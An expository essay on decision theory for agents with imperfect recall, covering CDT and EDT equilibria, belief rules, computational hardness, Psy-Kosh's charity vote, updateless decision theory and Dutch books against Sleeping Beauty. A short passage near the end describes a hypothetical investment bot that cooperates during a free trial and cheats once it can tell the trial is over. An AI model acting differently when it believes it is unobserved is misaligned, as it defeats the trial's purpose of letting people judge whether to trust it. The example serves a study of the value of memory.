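For any fixed probabilities at the opening choice, the expected payoff is linear in P(X), so either always choosing X or always choosing Y does at least as well as any mixture of the two. With Y, the payoff is P(R), which is at most 1. With X, it is 5 × P(L) × P(R), which reaches its maximum of 5/4 when both probabilities are 1/2. The ex ante optimal policy is therefore to choose between L and R by tossing a fair coin, with a new toss at each point, and then choose X.

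### What the agent believes at each choice

To define the two belief rules exactly, let P(*h*) be the prior probability that the agent reaches decision point *h* under its policy, and P(*z*) the prior probability of a complete course of events *z*. For an information set *I*, let V(*I*) be the sum of P(*h*) over its points, which is the expected number of visits to *I* and can exceed 1 when the agent is absentminded. Let P(*I*) be the probability of reaching *I* at least once.

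- Generalised thirding gives the agent a credence of P(*h*)/V(*I*) that it is at *h*.
- Generalised double halving gives it a credence of P(*z*)/P(*I*) that it is on *z*, if *z* passes through *I*, and 0 otherwise. If *z* passes through several points of *I*, the agent divides this credence equally among them.

Piccione and Rubinstein called beliefs that follow these rules consistent and Z-consistent, respectively. Halpern and Pass trace the first rule to a 1975 paper by Reinhard Selten. Stated in terms of courses of events, thirding sets the credence in *z* to P(*z*)/V(*I*) multiplied by the number of times *z* visits *I*, a factor that double halving leaves out.

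Under the best policy, the agent makes the opening choice once with probability 1/2 and twice with probability 1/2, so V is 3/2 and the credences are as follows.

| Course of events | Prior probability | Visits to the opening choice | Thirding | Double halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, then X | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| L, then L | 1/4 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| L, then R, then X | 1/4 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

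The agent's credence that it is at the first point is 2/3 under thirding and 3/4 under double halving. The two rules agree at the last choice, because no course of events passes through it twice. There, the agent thinks it is twice as likely that it chose R straight away as that it chose L first.

### Two tests for a policy

A policy is a *CDT equilibrium* if, at every information set the agent has some chance of reaching, each action the policy uses has the highest expected payoff available there. In calculating these payoffs, the agent weights the decision points by thirding and assumes that it follows the policy everywhere else, including at other visits to the same information set.

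A policy is an *EDT equilibrium* if, at every information set the agent has some chance of reaching, no other way of randomising there has a higher expected payoff. To calculate that payoff, the agent uses double halving and assumes that it randomises the same way on every visit to that information set and follows the policy at all others. EDT with double halving is one of the two pairings of decision theory and beliefs that give the right coupon price for Sleeping Beauty.

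The best policy passes both tests. For a CDT agent at the opening choice, L is worth 5/2 at the first point, because it leads to an even chance of 5, and 0 at the second. R is worth 0 at the first point, because X follows it, and 5 at the second. The agent has credence 2/3 in being at the first point and 1/3 in being at the second, so L and R are each worth 5/3 overall, while C is worth 0. At the last choice, X is worth 5/3 and Y is worth 2/3. An EDT agent who expects to choose X values the options at the opening choice by 5 × P(L) × P(R), which is highest when L and R each have probability 1/2, so it also follows the best policy.

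The other two pairings fail here too. A CDT agent that uses double halving values L at 15/8 and R at 5/4, so it chooses L, but an agent that chose L at every visit would get nothing. An EDT agent that uses thirding counts the winning course twice. It maximises 10 × P(L) × P(R)/(1 + P(L)), so it chooses L with probability 0.41, which reduces the average payoff to about 1.21.

### Worse policies that also pass

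Four policies in this game pass at least one of the tests.

| Opening choice | Last choice | Expected payoff | CDT equilibrium | EDT equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | Always X | 0 | Yes | No |
| L with probability 1/5, R with 4/5 | X with probability 1/4, Y with 3/4 | 4/5 | Yes | Yes |
| Always R | Always Y | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| L or R with equal probability | Always X | 5/4 | Yes | Yes |

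An agent that always chooses C and then X gets nothing, yet a CDT agent with this policy has no reason to change it. Winning the 5 takes two different actions at the opening choice, and the agent considers changing only one. At the opening choice, it is certain that it is at the first point, because it could reach the second only by choosing L. If it chose L this once, it would expect to choose C at the second point and get nothing. If it chose R, it would expect to choose X next and get nothing. At the last choice, it believes that it chose C, after which both actions yield nothing.

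An EDT agent would give up this policy, but only if it considers randomising. Choosing L every time is worth 0, and so is choosing R every time and then X, so C is as good as any other single action. But an even mixture of L and R is worth 5/4, so the EDT test has to cover mixtures. Single actions are enough for the CDT test, because a CDT agent values a mixture at the average value of the actions in it.

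Always choosing R and then Y passes both tests. If the agent expects to choose Y, its payoff is P(R), so it should always choose R. If it expects to have chosen R at the first point, Y yields 1 and X yields 0. The agent can do better only by changing its first and last choices together, and neither test covers such a change.

The policy worth 4/5 is also not the best, since the agent would get more by always choosing R and then Y. Checking each choice separately doesn't reveal this, because with the policy's probabilities of X and Y, no other mixture at the opening choice does better, and with its probabilities of L and R, X and Y are worth the same.

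The traps disappear if a fair coin makes the last choice for the agent. The expected payoff along the line between L and R is then 3 × P(R) − 2.5 × P(R)², and the only CDT equilibrium is the best policy, which uses L with probability 0.4 and R with probability 0.6 and is worth 0.9. (Tewolde and colleagues print these two probabilities the other way round.)

This kind of trap can also occur without absentmindedness. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an agent makes two turns, each left or right, and forgets the first before making the second. The payoff is 2 for two right turns, 1 for two left turns, and 0 for one of each. Turning left twice is an equilibrium of both kinds, no matter how much the payoff for two right turns is increased.

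Suppose a different member of a team controls each information set, and all members receive the same payoff. A policy is an EDT equilibrium exactly when no member can raise that payoff by changing only their own part of the policy. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) uses this connection in the other direction, treating a team game as one agent's decision problem without absentmindedness. In such problems, the CDT and EDT equilibria are the same.

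A game with only one information set has only one team member, so every EDT equilibrium is ex ante optimal. The absent-minded driver problem is such a game. An EDT driver therefore always continues when the payoffs are 20, 10 and 50, which can trap a CDT driver.

### Why a one-time change can follow the slope

Every ex ante optimal policy is an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium. Piccione and Rubinstein proved in 1997 that optimal policies are CDT equilibria, and Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer set out both relationships in a 2022 working paper.

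In the proof, an EDT agent at an information set *I* uses double halving, so it adds up the payoffs of the courses *z* that pass through *I*, each weighted by P(*z*)/P(*I*). Its choice at *I* cannot affect P(*I*), because the agent must reach *I* before it can act there. Nor can that choice affect any course that misses *I*. So the agent ranks its options at *I* as it would have in advance, with its choices at other information sets fixed. A policy that is best overall must also be best among policies that differ only in the choice at *I*.

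The second half of the proof relies on the slope of the ex ante payoff. Suppose the agent raises the probability of an action *a* by a tiny amount ε at every visit to *I*. The probability of each course is a product, so the change in the expected payoff has a part proportional to ε and parts proportional to ε² and higher powers. The first part comes from cases where the extra probability makes a difference at one visit, and the others from cases where it makes a difference at two or more. When ε is small enough, only the first part matters, and dividing it by ε gives the slope:

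slope for *a* = sum over the points *h* in *I* of P(*h*) × (payoff from taking *a* at *h* and then following the policy).

Thirding gives each point a credence of P(*h*)/V(*I*), so this sum is equal to

V(*I*) × (expected payoff of *a* for a CDT agent who uses thirding).

To a first approximation, a small change to every visit therefore has the effect of a one-time change multiplied by the expected number of visits. Under the best policy in the three-action game, the agent makes the opening choice 3/2 times on average, and a CDT agent values L at 5/3. The product is 5/2, which is also the slope of the payoff formula in P(L), namely 5 × P(R) × P(X).

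The probabilities must add up to 1, so the agent can raise one action's probability only by lowering another's. The gain depends on the difference between the two actions' slopes. At an EDT equilibrium, no shift of probability at a single information set improves the payoff, not even a small one, so no action there can have a steeper slope than one the policy uses. Dividing all the slopes by V(*I*) doesn't change their order, so for a CDT agent no action has a higher expected payoff than one the policy uses, and the policy is a CDT equilibrium.

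The argument doesn't work in reverse because a slope measures only the effect of very small changes. When the agent always chooses C and then X, all the slopes at the opening choice are zero. If it moves probability ε from C evenly to L and R, it gains 5ε²/4. Moving 1% gains only 0.000125, but moving all the probability gains 5/4.

In optimisation, a point that satisfies the slope conditions for a maximum is called a *KKT point*, after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the CDT equilibria of a one-player game are exactly the KKT points of its ex ante payoff. Such a point can be the global maximum, a lower local maximum, or not a maximum at all.

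An agent that already has the best policy can therefore confirm, taking that policy as given, that it has no reason to change. But an agent that expects to choose R and then Y can confirm that policy just as easily, even though it is worth 1 and the best policy is worth 5/4. To discover the difference, the agent has to compare whole policies, as it would when planning.

### How hard the best policy is to find

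The best policy was easy to find here because the payoff formula has only two terms. In general, finding it means maximising a polynomial. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan prove in *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) that every polynomial whose variables are probabilities is the expected payoff of some one-player game.

Their example is 3*x*² + 5*xy* − 8*y*² − 1. Chance first picks one of the four terms, each with probability 1/4. For 3*x*², the agent faces two decision points in the same information set and stays on the path with probability *x* at each. If it stays both times it gets 12, and otherwise nothing. The payoff is 12 rather than 3 because chance picks this term only a quarter of the time. The path for 5*xy* has one decision point from each of two information sets and a payoff of 20, and the other two terms work the same way.

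A method that could solve every such game could therefore maximise every such polynomial, which is a hard problem. Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast method can check the evidence for a "yes". A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such fast method exists.

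Tewolde and colleagues show that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy reaches a given expected payoff. One of their proofs uses a game built from a list of conditions, each with three unknowns, such as "A is true, or B is false, or D is true". Chance picks a condition, and the agent says "true" or "false" for each of its unknowns in turn. When the agent answers for A, it doesn't know which condition chance picked or what it has already said. It gets a payoff of 1 if its answers satisfy the condition.

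The agent can get 1 every time only if a single set of answers satisfies every condition on the list. Deciding whether such a set exists is a standard NP-hard problem. The agent in this quiz is never absentminded, since it answers at most once for each unknown. If each condition has three different unknowns, the agent would get 7/8 on average by tossing a coin for every answer. But Tewolde and colleagues (2024) note that even approximating the best result is hard. For any fixed margin below 1/8, it is NP-hard to tell whether the best policy gets 1 or falls short of 1 by at least that margin.

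Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1992 that a fast method can find the best policy for an agent with perfect recall. For an absentminded agent, finding the exact best policy is at least as hard as any problem in NP and possibly harder. Gimbert and colleagues show that this problem is equivalent to deciding whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Part of the difficulty is that the best probabilities may have no exact formula using ordinary arithmetic and roots. In one simple game from Tewolde and colleagues, the only solution uses such a probability, about 0.584.

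Finding a CDT equilibrium is easier, because the agent can start from any policy and keep making small changes that improve it. Problems of this kind belong to the class CLS, short for "continuous local search". Solving one means finding a point where small steps no longer improve a smooth function by more than a tiny amount. Such a point always exists if the function is defined on a bounded region, because the function cannot keep rising forever. A problem is *complete* for CLS if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

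Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding an approximate CDT equilibrium is CLS-complete under one condition. Each information set that the agent can visit must have an easily computed, positive lower bound on its expected number of visits that holds for every policy. The driver's problem meets this condition because he always reaches the first exit. The three-action game does not, since an agent that chooses L with probability 0.999 and R otherwise reaches the last choice only about once in 500 games.

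The proof needs this condition because it divides the slope by the expected number of visits, and dividing by a tiny number magnifies any error. The 2024 paper removes the condition by measuring in advance how much a change would gain. A mistake that lowers the payoff by 1 at a point the agent reaches once in 500 games then counts as a loss of only 0.002. The paper argues that this is a better measure for teams and AI agents, whose aim is the overall result. It also shows that a fast method can find a CDT equilibrium if moderate precision is enough.

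Finding an EDT equilibrium is harder in general, because even checking one requires maximising a polynomial at each information set. If the number of actions at each information set has a fixed limit, the problem is complete for PLS. This class covers step-by-step improvement among separate options, and researchers believe it is larger than CLS. The 2024 paper raises the question of whether this makes CDT more suitable for agents with limited computing power.

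CDT equilibria are easier to find, which is a reason to use CDT reasoning as a search method but only a weak reason to accept the result. They are easier to find partly because there are more of them, including worthless ones such as always choosing C and then X. Finding a good one is still hard, because deciding whether a game has a CDT equilibrium worth at least a given amount is NP-hard.

### What it would be worth to remember

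An agent that remembered its moves in the three-action game would choose L, then R, then X, and get 5 every time, four times what the best forgetful policy gets. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) calls this ratio the value of recall.

The value of recall includes only the benefit of remembering what the player once knew. In one example, the best payoff rises from 2/3 to 3/2 when the player regains her memory, and to 2 if she also learns the result of a chance move that she never saw. The value of recall is therefore 9/4 (3/2 divided by 2/3), not 3 (2 divided by 2/3).

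In a one-player game, forgetting can lower the best payoff only if there is absentmindedness or a chance move. Berker and colleagues set a limit on the loss from each. For absentmindedness, they ask how often a forgetful player could follow the route to a given endpoint. In the three-action game, the route to the payoff of 5 uses L and R once each at the opening choice, so the player can follow it with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. This guarantees her an average payoff of at least 5/4, so memory can multiply her best average payoff by at most 4.

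The limit is exact in this game, but it can be too high in others. The driver would get 4 if he could remember the exits and averages 4/3 without memory, so memory triples his payoff. The same method only limits the gain to a factor of 4, because it considers one endpoint at a time, while his best policy sometimes gets him home and sometimes to the motel.

The loss can be very large. Berker and colleagues describe a player called Lenny who receives a payoff of 1 if he chooses one action for the first half of a series of rounds and another for the second half. He forgets everything after each round, so his best strategy is to toss a fair coin each time. With ten rounds, he wins once in 1,024 attempts on average, whereas with memory he would always win.

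In their example of a chance move, a player called Dory sees one of *n* equally likely options and has to repeat it twice. She gets it right the first time but then forgets what she saw and did, so she wins with probability 1/*n*. Dory is not absentminded, since she can tell her first choice from her second.

More memory never lowers the best payoff of a single player, because she can ignore what she remembers. But it can add worse equilibria. She may have a bad plan for a situation she now recognises, and avoid the situation because of that plan. Since she never reaches it, neither the CDT test nor the EDT test detects the mistake. Berker and colleagues solve this with stricter tests, based on policies that give every action at least a small probability. With perfect recall, only optimal policies pass these tests.

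### When there are other players

A single player always has an ex ante optimal policy, so both kinds of equilibrium exist. With several players, the natural counterpart to an optimal policy is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. Every finite game with perfect recall has a Nash equilibrium if the players can randomise, but games with imperfect recall may not.

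Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, show this by having a policeman chase the absent-minded driver. He can wait at the first exit or at the end of the highway, and a camera at the second exit ensures that he catches her there. She continues with probability *p* at each exit, and he waits at the first with probability *q*. She escapes if she passes both exits while he is at the first, or leaves at the first while he is at the end, so her chance of escaping is

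*p*²*q* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

Unlike the payoff in the original problem, this payoff curves upwards as *p* changes (or is a straight line if *q* is 0), so her best reply is either to always continue or to always leave. No pair of policies is stable. If she always continues, he should wait at the end, in which case she should leave. If she always leaves, he should wait at the first exit, in which case she should continue.

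The game has CDT equilibria, as Lambert and colleagues prove all finite games do. In one of them, the driver continues with probability 0.62 and the policeman waits at the first exit with probability 0.45. She escapes 38% of the time, and changing her choice at only one exit would not help her. But she would escape 55% of the time if she always left at the first exit. Against this policeman, 0.62 is the worst probability she could choose, and the slope is zero there because her chance of escape is at its minimum.

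The game has no EDT equilibrium. Each player has only one information set, so an EDT equilibrium would also be a Nash equilibrium. Games without absentmindedness always have EDT equilibria, because the two tests agree in those games, but they can still lack a Nash equilibrium. For example, in the 2024 paper by Tewolde and colleagues, a footballer picks a side before the whistle and again just before a penalty kick, having forgotten her first choice. She can score only if the two match. The goalkeeper knows where to jump if she is predictable, but she may pick two different sides if she randomises.

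The footballer could solve this by tossing a coin once and following the result both times. Halpern and Pass allow players to randomise over whole policies in this way before the game begins, which restores Nash equilibria. Tewolde and colleagues exclude this because a player who follows an earlier coin toss is in effect remembering the result.

Deciding whether a game with several forgetful players has a Nash or EDT equilibrium is also very hard, probably harder than any problem in NP. A game always has a Nash equilibrium if each player's payoff curves downwards or is straight as that player's own probabilities change. But *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) shows that this condition is hard to check. Finding an approximate CDT equilibrium is about as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game.

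Memory can also harm a player when other players anticipate how it will be used. Berker and colleagues imagine that Alice is deciding whether to let an investment bot called Bobble manage her money after a free trial. Bobble can cooperate or cheat in each stage. If it cannot tell the trial from the real investment, it cooperates in both, because cheating would probably expose it during the trial. Alice knows this and invests, and both of them profit. If Bobble can remember whether the trial is over, it will cooperate during the trial and then take the money. Alice expects this and declines to invest, so both end up with less.

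## The charity vote: when each copy's update leads all of them wrong

Reasoning from inside a situation can lead people away from the best plan even when nobody forgets anything. Suppose ten people who care about the same charity go into separate rooms, and an organiser tosses a fair coin. On heads, the organiser picks one person at random to be a decider. On tails, nine of them become deciders. The organiser tells each person only whether they are a decider, and each decider then votes yes or no. If every decider votes yes, the charity gets $1,000 on tails but $100 on heads. If they all vote no, it gets $700 either way. If they disagree, it gets nothing.

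Before the toss, a policy of voting yes is worth ½ × 1,000 + ½ × 100 = 550 and a policy of voting no is worth 700, so the ten should agree to vote no. Tossing coins to choose their votes would make things worse, because the deciders might then disagree.

Now one of them, Ann, learns that she is a decider. The chance of this was nine in ten on tails and one in ten on heads, so her credence in tails rises to 9/10. By her new credence, if all the deciders vote yes, the charity can expect 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, which is more than $700. But every decider can make the same calculation, and if they all act on it, the charity gets $550 on average.

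The problem comes from Psy-Kosh, a user of the online rationality forum LessWrong, whose version had twenty people drawing marbles. Psy-Kosh wanted to show that the trouble can arise without copying anyone or erasing any memories. The forum post *Solve Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem* restates the problem with the charity and the amounts above. In "anthropic" problems, people draw conclusions from their own existence or their place in the world.

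### Where the calculation goes wrong

Ann's credence is correct. If the coin lands heads, one of the ten people is the only decider, and if it lands tails, one is the only non-decider. That person could be any of the ten, so there are twenty equally likely outcomes. Ann is a decider in ten of them, and the coin lands tails in nine of those ten.

The figure of $910 is also correct. If the group repeated the vote many times and the deciders always voted yes, the donations would average $910 when Ann was a decider. When she wasn't, heads would be nine times as likely as tails, and the donations would average only $190. Ann would be a decider half the time, so the overall average would be $550.

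Ann's mistake is to use the 910, which assumes she is a decider, to choose a policy that other people will also follow when she isn't. She would be right to vote yes if all the deciders could vote yes when she was one of them and no when she wasn't. That rule would be worth ½ × 910 + ½ × 700 = 805. But the others can't follow it, because they don't know whether Ann is a decider.

The same mistake looks like double counting if we add up all the deciders' calculations. Compared with voting no, voting yes gains the charity 300 on tails and loses it 600 on heads. Nine deciders each count the full gain on tails, but only one counts the loss on heads. Averaged over the coin flip, their calculations add up to a gain of ½ × 9 × 300 − ½ × 600 = 1,050, although the charity loses 150 on average.

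### Ten people or ten copies

Several commenters on the post object that Ann can't count on the $1,000, because the charity gets it only if eight other people also vote yes. What she should assume about the other voters depends on her decision theory.

Under CDT, she treats the others' votes as fixed. If she expects them to vote no, voting yes is worth only 10, because the votes would disagree if the coin lands tails, while voting no is worth 700. If she expects them to vote yes, voting yes is worth 910 and voting no is worth 70. So whether they have all agreed to vote no or to vote yes, she has no reason to break the agreement.

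With EDT, she takes her own vote as evidence of theirs. If she is certain that they reason as she does, she compares 910 with 700 and votes yes. She could be much less certain and still vote yes. Suppose she thinks that on tails there is a probability *r* that the other eight will all match her vote, whichever way she votes, and that otherwise the deciders will disagree. Then yes is worth 10 + 900*r* and no is worth 70 + 630*r*, so she votes yes if *r* is above 2/9.

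Thirding and double halving both give Ann a probability of 9/10 for tails, because she knows who she is and votes at most once. The rules give different answers if we replace the ten people with ten indistinguishable copies of one agent. Thirding still gives tails 9/10, because nine copies vote if the coin lands tails and only one votes if it lands heads. Double halving gives tails 1/2, because at least one copy becomes a decider whichever way the coin lands.

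| Voters | Reasoning | Credence in tails | Votes the agent would keep to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people | CDT, either belief rule | 9/10 | No or yes |
| Ten people | EDT, either belief rule | 9/10 | Yes |
| Ten copies | CDT with thirding | 9/10 | No or yes |
| Ten copies | CDT with double halving | 1/2 | No or yes |
| Ten copies | EDT with thirding | 9/10 | Yes |
| Ten copies | EDT with double halving | 1/2 | No |

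(The EDT rows assume that each voter is sure the others will vote the same way.)

Only a copy that combines EDT with double halving arrives at the plan without already expecting the others to follow it. If the voters are ten different people, no combination does this. CDT can keep them to a good agreement, but if they had no chance to make one, it doesn't determine how they should vote.

One commenter suggests that the deciders should reason as a single group. The group always learns that it has at least one member, so it learns nothing about the coin and keeps its credence at 1/2. This gives the right vote but is not a good account of what Ann should believe. She knows that she in particular is a decider, so if someone offered her a private bet on the coin, she should treat tails as nine times as likely as heads.

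### Coloured rooms and a share of the responsibility

Psy-Kosh was responding to a puzzle by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory, in which someone wakes as one of twenty copies. If a coin landed heads, eighteen copies wake in green rooms and two in red rooms. If it landed tails, the numbers are reversed. An experimenter asks the copies in green rooms whether to pay each of them $1 and take $3 from each copy in a red room, and makes these transfers only if they all say yes. The copies care equally about one another.

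If the coin lands heads, eighteen rooms are green and the copies gain 18 − 6 = 12 in total. If it lands tails, two rooms are green and they lose 54 − 2 = 52. The deal's expected value in advance is therefore ½ × 12 − ½ × 52 = −20. But a copy that wakes in a green room and raises its credence in heads to 9/10 values the deal at 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 52 = 5.60, so it says yes.

Yudkowsky took this as a reason for an agent to change itself so that it no longer updates on this kind of evidence. Psy-Kosh's version makes that conclusion harder to accept. In it, twenty ordinary people each draw a marble from one of two buckets, one mostly green and the other mostly red, and a person who draws green has ordinary evidence that the bucket is mostly green. An argument against updating in the coloured rooms would also apply to the marbles.

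Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that the copies could instead keep the update and divide the responsibility for their joint decision. In the charity vote, a decider would count one ninth of the donation on tails and all of it on heads. Voting yes is then worth 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = 110, and voting no is worth 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = 140. These are one fifth of the original values, 550 and 700, because there are five deciders on average. In the coloured rooms, the same method values the deal at −2, a tenth of its value in advance, because there are ten green rooms on average.

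Dividing the payoff among the deciders works because it cancels the extra weight the update gives to results with many deciders. Unlike changing the belief rule, it also works for ten different people. But it is an odd way to assign responsibility. If the other eight deciders vote yes on tails, a no from Ann costs the charity the whole $1,000, not a ninth of it. She would also be wrong to divide the payoff of a private bet that only she could take. To know when to divide, and by how much, she has to ask how many people are using her reasoning to make the same joint decision, and by then she is already comparing policies.

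### Choosing the policy first

Wei Dai's solution is to compare policies directly. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) treats an agent as an algorithm that takes its memories and observations as input and returns a decision. The agent considers every place where the world runs this algorithm, or an equivalent one, on the same input. It then picks the output with the best overall results.

This first version picks an output for one input at a time. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a version that compares complete policies:

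1. List every policy, meaning every way of assigning an action to each possible observation.
2. Score each policy by its expected payoff, using the probabilities the agent had before it observed anything.
3. Keep the policy with the highest score.
4. After an observation, take the action that this policy assigns to it.

In symbols, the score of a policy *f* is

EU(*f*) = sum over all courses of events *E* of M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*),

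where M(*f*, *E*) is the probability of *E* if the agent follows *f*, and U(*E*) is the value of *E*. Comparing complete policies also avoids the trap in the three-action game of always choosing R and then Y.

In the charity vote, "vote yes if you are a decider" scores 550 and "vote no if you are a decider" scores 700. Ann therefore votes no, without using the updated probability of 9/10. *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai's post on the highway problem, describes the trip as a short program that runs the driver's decision procedure at each exit with a fresh random input. The best procedure leaves the highway for a third of the possible inputs, which matches the driver's plan, and it doesn't use the probability of being at the first exit. Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory applies a version of this approach to problems about duplicated and similar agents.

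LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives a practical reason for wanting plans and later choices to agree. An AI system that expects to depart from its own plans has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky.

### Whether the agent ignores what it knows

An obvious objection is that Ann has learned that tails is nine times as likely as heads, and it seems irrational for her to vote as if she hadn't.

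Part of the answer is that a policy can assign different actions to different observations. One commenter imagines an outsider who opens one of the ten doors at random, sees whether the person inside is a decider, and then chooses yes or no for the whole group. The outsider has four policies to compare:

- always no: 700
- always yes: 550
- yes if the person is a decider, and otherwise no: 805
- no if the person is a decider, and otherwise yes: 445

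An updateless outsider who opens Ann's door and finds a decider therefore says yes. Ann has the same evidence and the same credence of 9/10, but she should vote no because her policy has a different effect when the coin lands heads. In that case, the outsider's policy leads to a yes only one time in ten, because the other nine times the person behind the door isn't a decider. The policy of voting yes as a decider leads to a yes every time, because there is always a decider to follow it.

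Wei Dai gives an example in which the updateless method reproduces ordinary Bayesian reasoning. An urn contains five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red and is scored for accuracy. The best policy is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. So the agent starts at 5/10, moves to 4/9 if the first ball is red, and to 3/8 if the second is red too. It adjusts to each draw without separately revising its beliefs.

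Updating first and then counting copies can go wrong even with ordinary evidence. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considers an agent that gives a mathematical statement a credence of 1/2, then sees a calculator that is right 99% of the time report that the statement is true. The agent believes that many copies of itself elsewhere have the same kind of calculator, and it cares about their total winnings. It can bet on the statement, winning $1 if it is true and losing $1,000 if it is false.

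An EDT agent that has updated to 99% reasons that if the statement is true, 99% of its copies will see the same report and win, and if the statement is false, only 1% will see that report and lose. Per copy, it expects 0.99 × 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000, or about 88 cents, so it bets. But a policy of betting after this report loses about $4.50 per copy when evaluated with the prior probabilities. The best policy is to risk no more than $99 to win $1, which is also what someone without copies should do after updating to 99%.

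These examples rebut the charge that an updateless agent ignores evidence, but part of the objection remains. When Ann scores her policy, she includes outcomes in which Bob is the only decider, even though she knows they haven't happened. Copies without names don't have to do this, because a copy that learns it is a decider can't rule out either side of the coin. The updateless vote is therefore easier to defend for copies than for different people.

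*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) argues for acting on what one knows now. DiGiovanni agrees that an agent should commit to the best policy if it can do so beforehand. But an agent that made no commitment has no reason to choose as if it were still planning, since the possibilities it has ruled out don't exist. DiGiovanni also argues that an agent's beliefs about the world shouldn't depend on which decision theory it accepts or whether it cares about other people.

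The point about beliefs seems right and supports Ann's 9/10, but it doesn't follow that she should vote yes. If ten people who were sure they reasoned alike followed DiGiovanni's advice without an earlier agreement, they would cost the charity $150 on average, and any of them could have worked this out in advance. Someone who cares about the charity's average donation therefore has a good reason to follow the policy of voting no, though someone who cares only about the donation in the case they are actually in can still cite the $910 expected from voting yes.

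The objection is stronger if the agent can see everything that matters to its payoff. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz criticises a close relative of the updateless approach with an example in which someone can take one or both of two transparent boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if a reliable predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Schwarz argues that it is rational to take both, because the person can see what is in them and gets $1,000 more that way. Ann, however, still doesn't know how the coin landed.

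### Rooms that differ only in colour

Two decision makers can be alike and still be distinguishable, for example by their names. Conitzer (2015) uses the same kind of likeness in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* to construct bets that guarantee a loss for a single person.

Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she doesn't remember Monday. One fair coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. Before the experiment, a bookmaker offers her a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, the bookmaker offers her another bet, which costs 24 and pays 33 if Tuesday's room is not grey.

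| Monday's room | Tuesday's room | Bet before the experiment | Bets in white and black rooms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| White | Black | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |
| Black | White | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |
| Black | Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |

When Beauty wakes in a white room, she can rule out only the last row. Each of the other three rows includes exactly one waking in a white room, so thirding and double halving both give each of these rows a credence of 1/3. Her credence that there is no grey room is therefore 2/3.

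A CDT agent values the bet in front of her at ⅔ × 9 − ⅓ × 24 = −2 and refuses it. An EDT agent sees no reason to choose differently because of the room's colour, so if she accepts in a white room, she also accepts in a black one. She values accepting at ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = 4, and accepts. The same reasoning applies in a black room. Together with the bet she took before the experiment, which was worth 1 on average, this guarantees her an overall loss of 2.

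She makes the same mistake as Ann. She counts what she would win by accepting in a black room, but she has ruled out black on Monday and grey on Tuesday, the only case in which accepting there loses. Judged in advance, always accepting in white and black rooms loses 3 on average. An updateless agent therefore takes the bet offered before the experiment and refuses the others.

Briggs proved that a halfer who uses EDT is safe from Dutch books, but Conitzer points out that the proof assumes Beauty has the same information at every waking. Here EDT again counts the bet at both wakings. Halving no longer offsets this, because only one of those wakings is in a white room and halving gives the same credences as thirding.

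This is a problem for *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), which defends halving by rejecting CDT in favour of EDT for the Sleeping Beauty problem. That defence works when the wakings are indistinguishable, but it fails here because of a difference in colour that has nothing to do with the bets.

### How alike the copies must be

An EDT agent could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer replies that we can add to the story that a brain examination has shown Beauty that the colour of a room doesn't affect how she decides. She would then have no good reason to treat the two choices as unrelated.

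Even a fairly weak resemblance between the two choices is enough to cause the loss. The bet in front of her is worth −2 on its own. If accepting it raises her credence that she accepts in any black room by *d*, this adds ⅔ × 9 × *d* = 6*d* to its value, so she accepts whenever *d* is above 1/3. Halving no longer prevents the loss if there is a small difference in what she sees.

Beauty could also treat all white and black wakings as one group and leave out the grey ones when she forms her beliefs. Her credence that there is no grey room would then be 1/2. An EDT agent would value the bet at ½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −3, as in advance, and refuse. Conitzer considers a grouping of this kind, based on Bostrom's work, and objects that the only apparent reason to leave out the grey wakings is that nobody offers a bet during them. It would be strange for a bookmaker's plans to determine what Beauty should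 believe about a coin.

Memory loss isn't essential either. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two people who think alike and share a bank account. One wakes whenever the original Beauty would have woken in a white room, and the other whenever she would have woken in a black room. Both accept the bets for the same reason, and together they are certain to lose 2. Conitzer is less sure that this makes them irrational, because rational individuals can do badly as a group, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Unlike the prisoners, though, these two want exactly the same thing. Conitzer sees the result as a serious problem for EDT. But *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two other situations in which a CDT agent voluntarily loses money.

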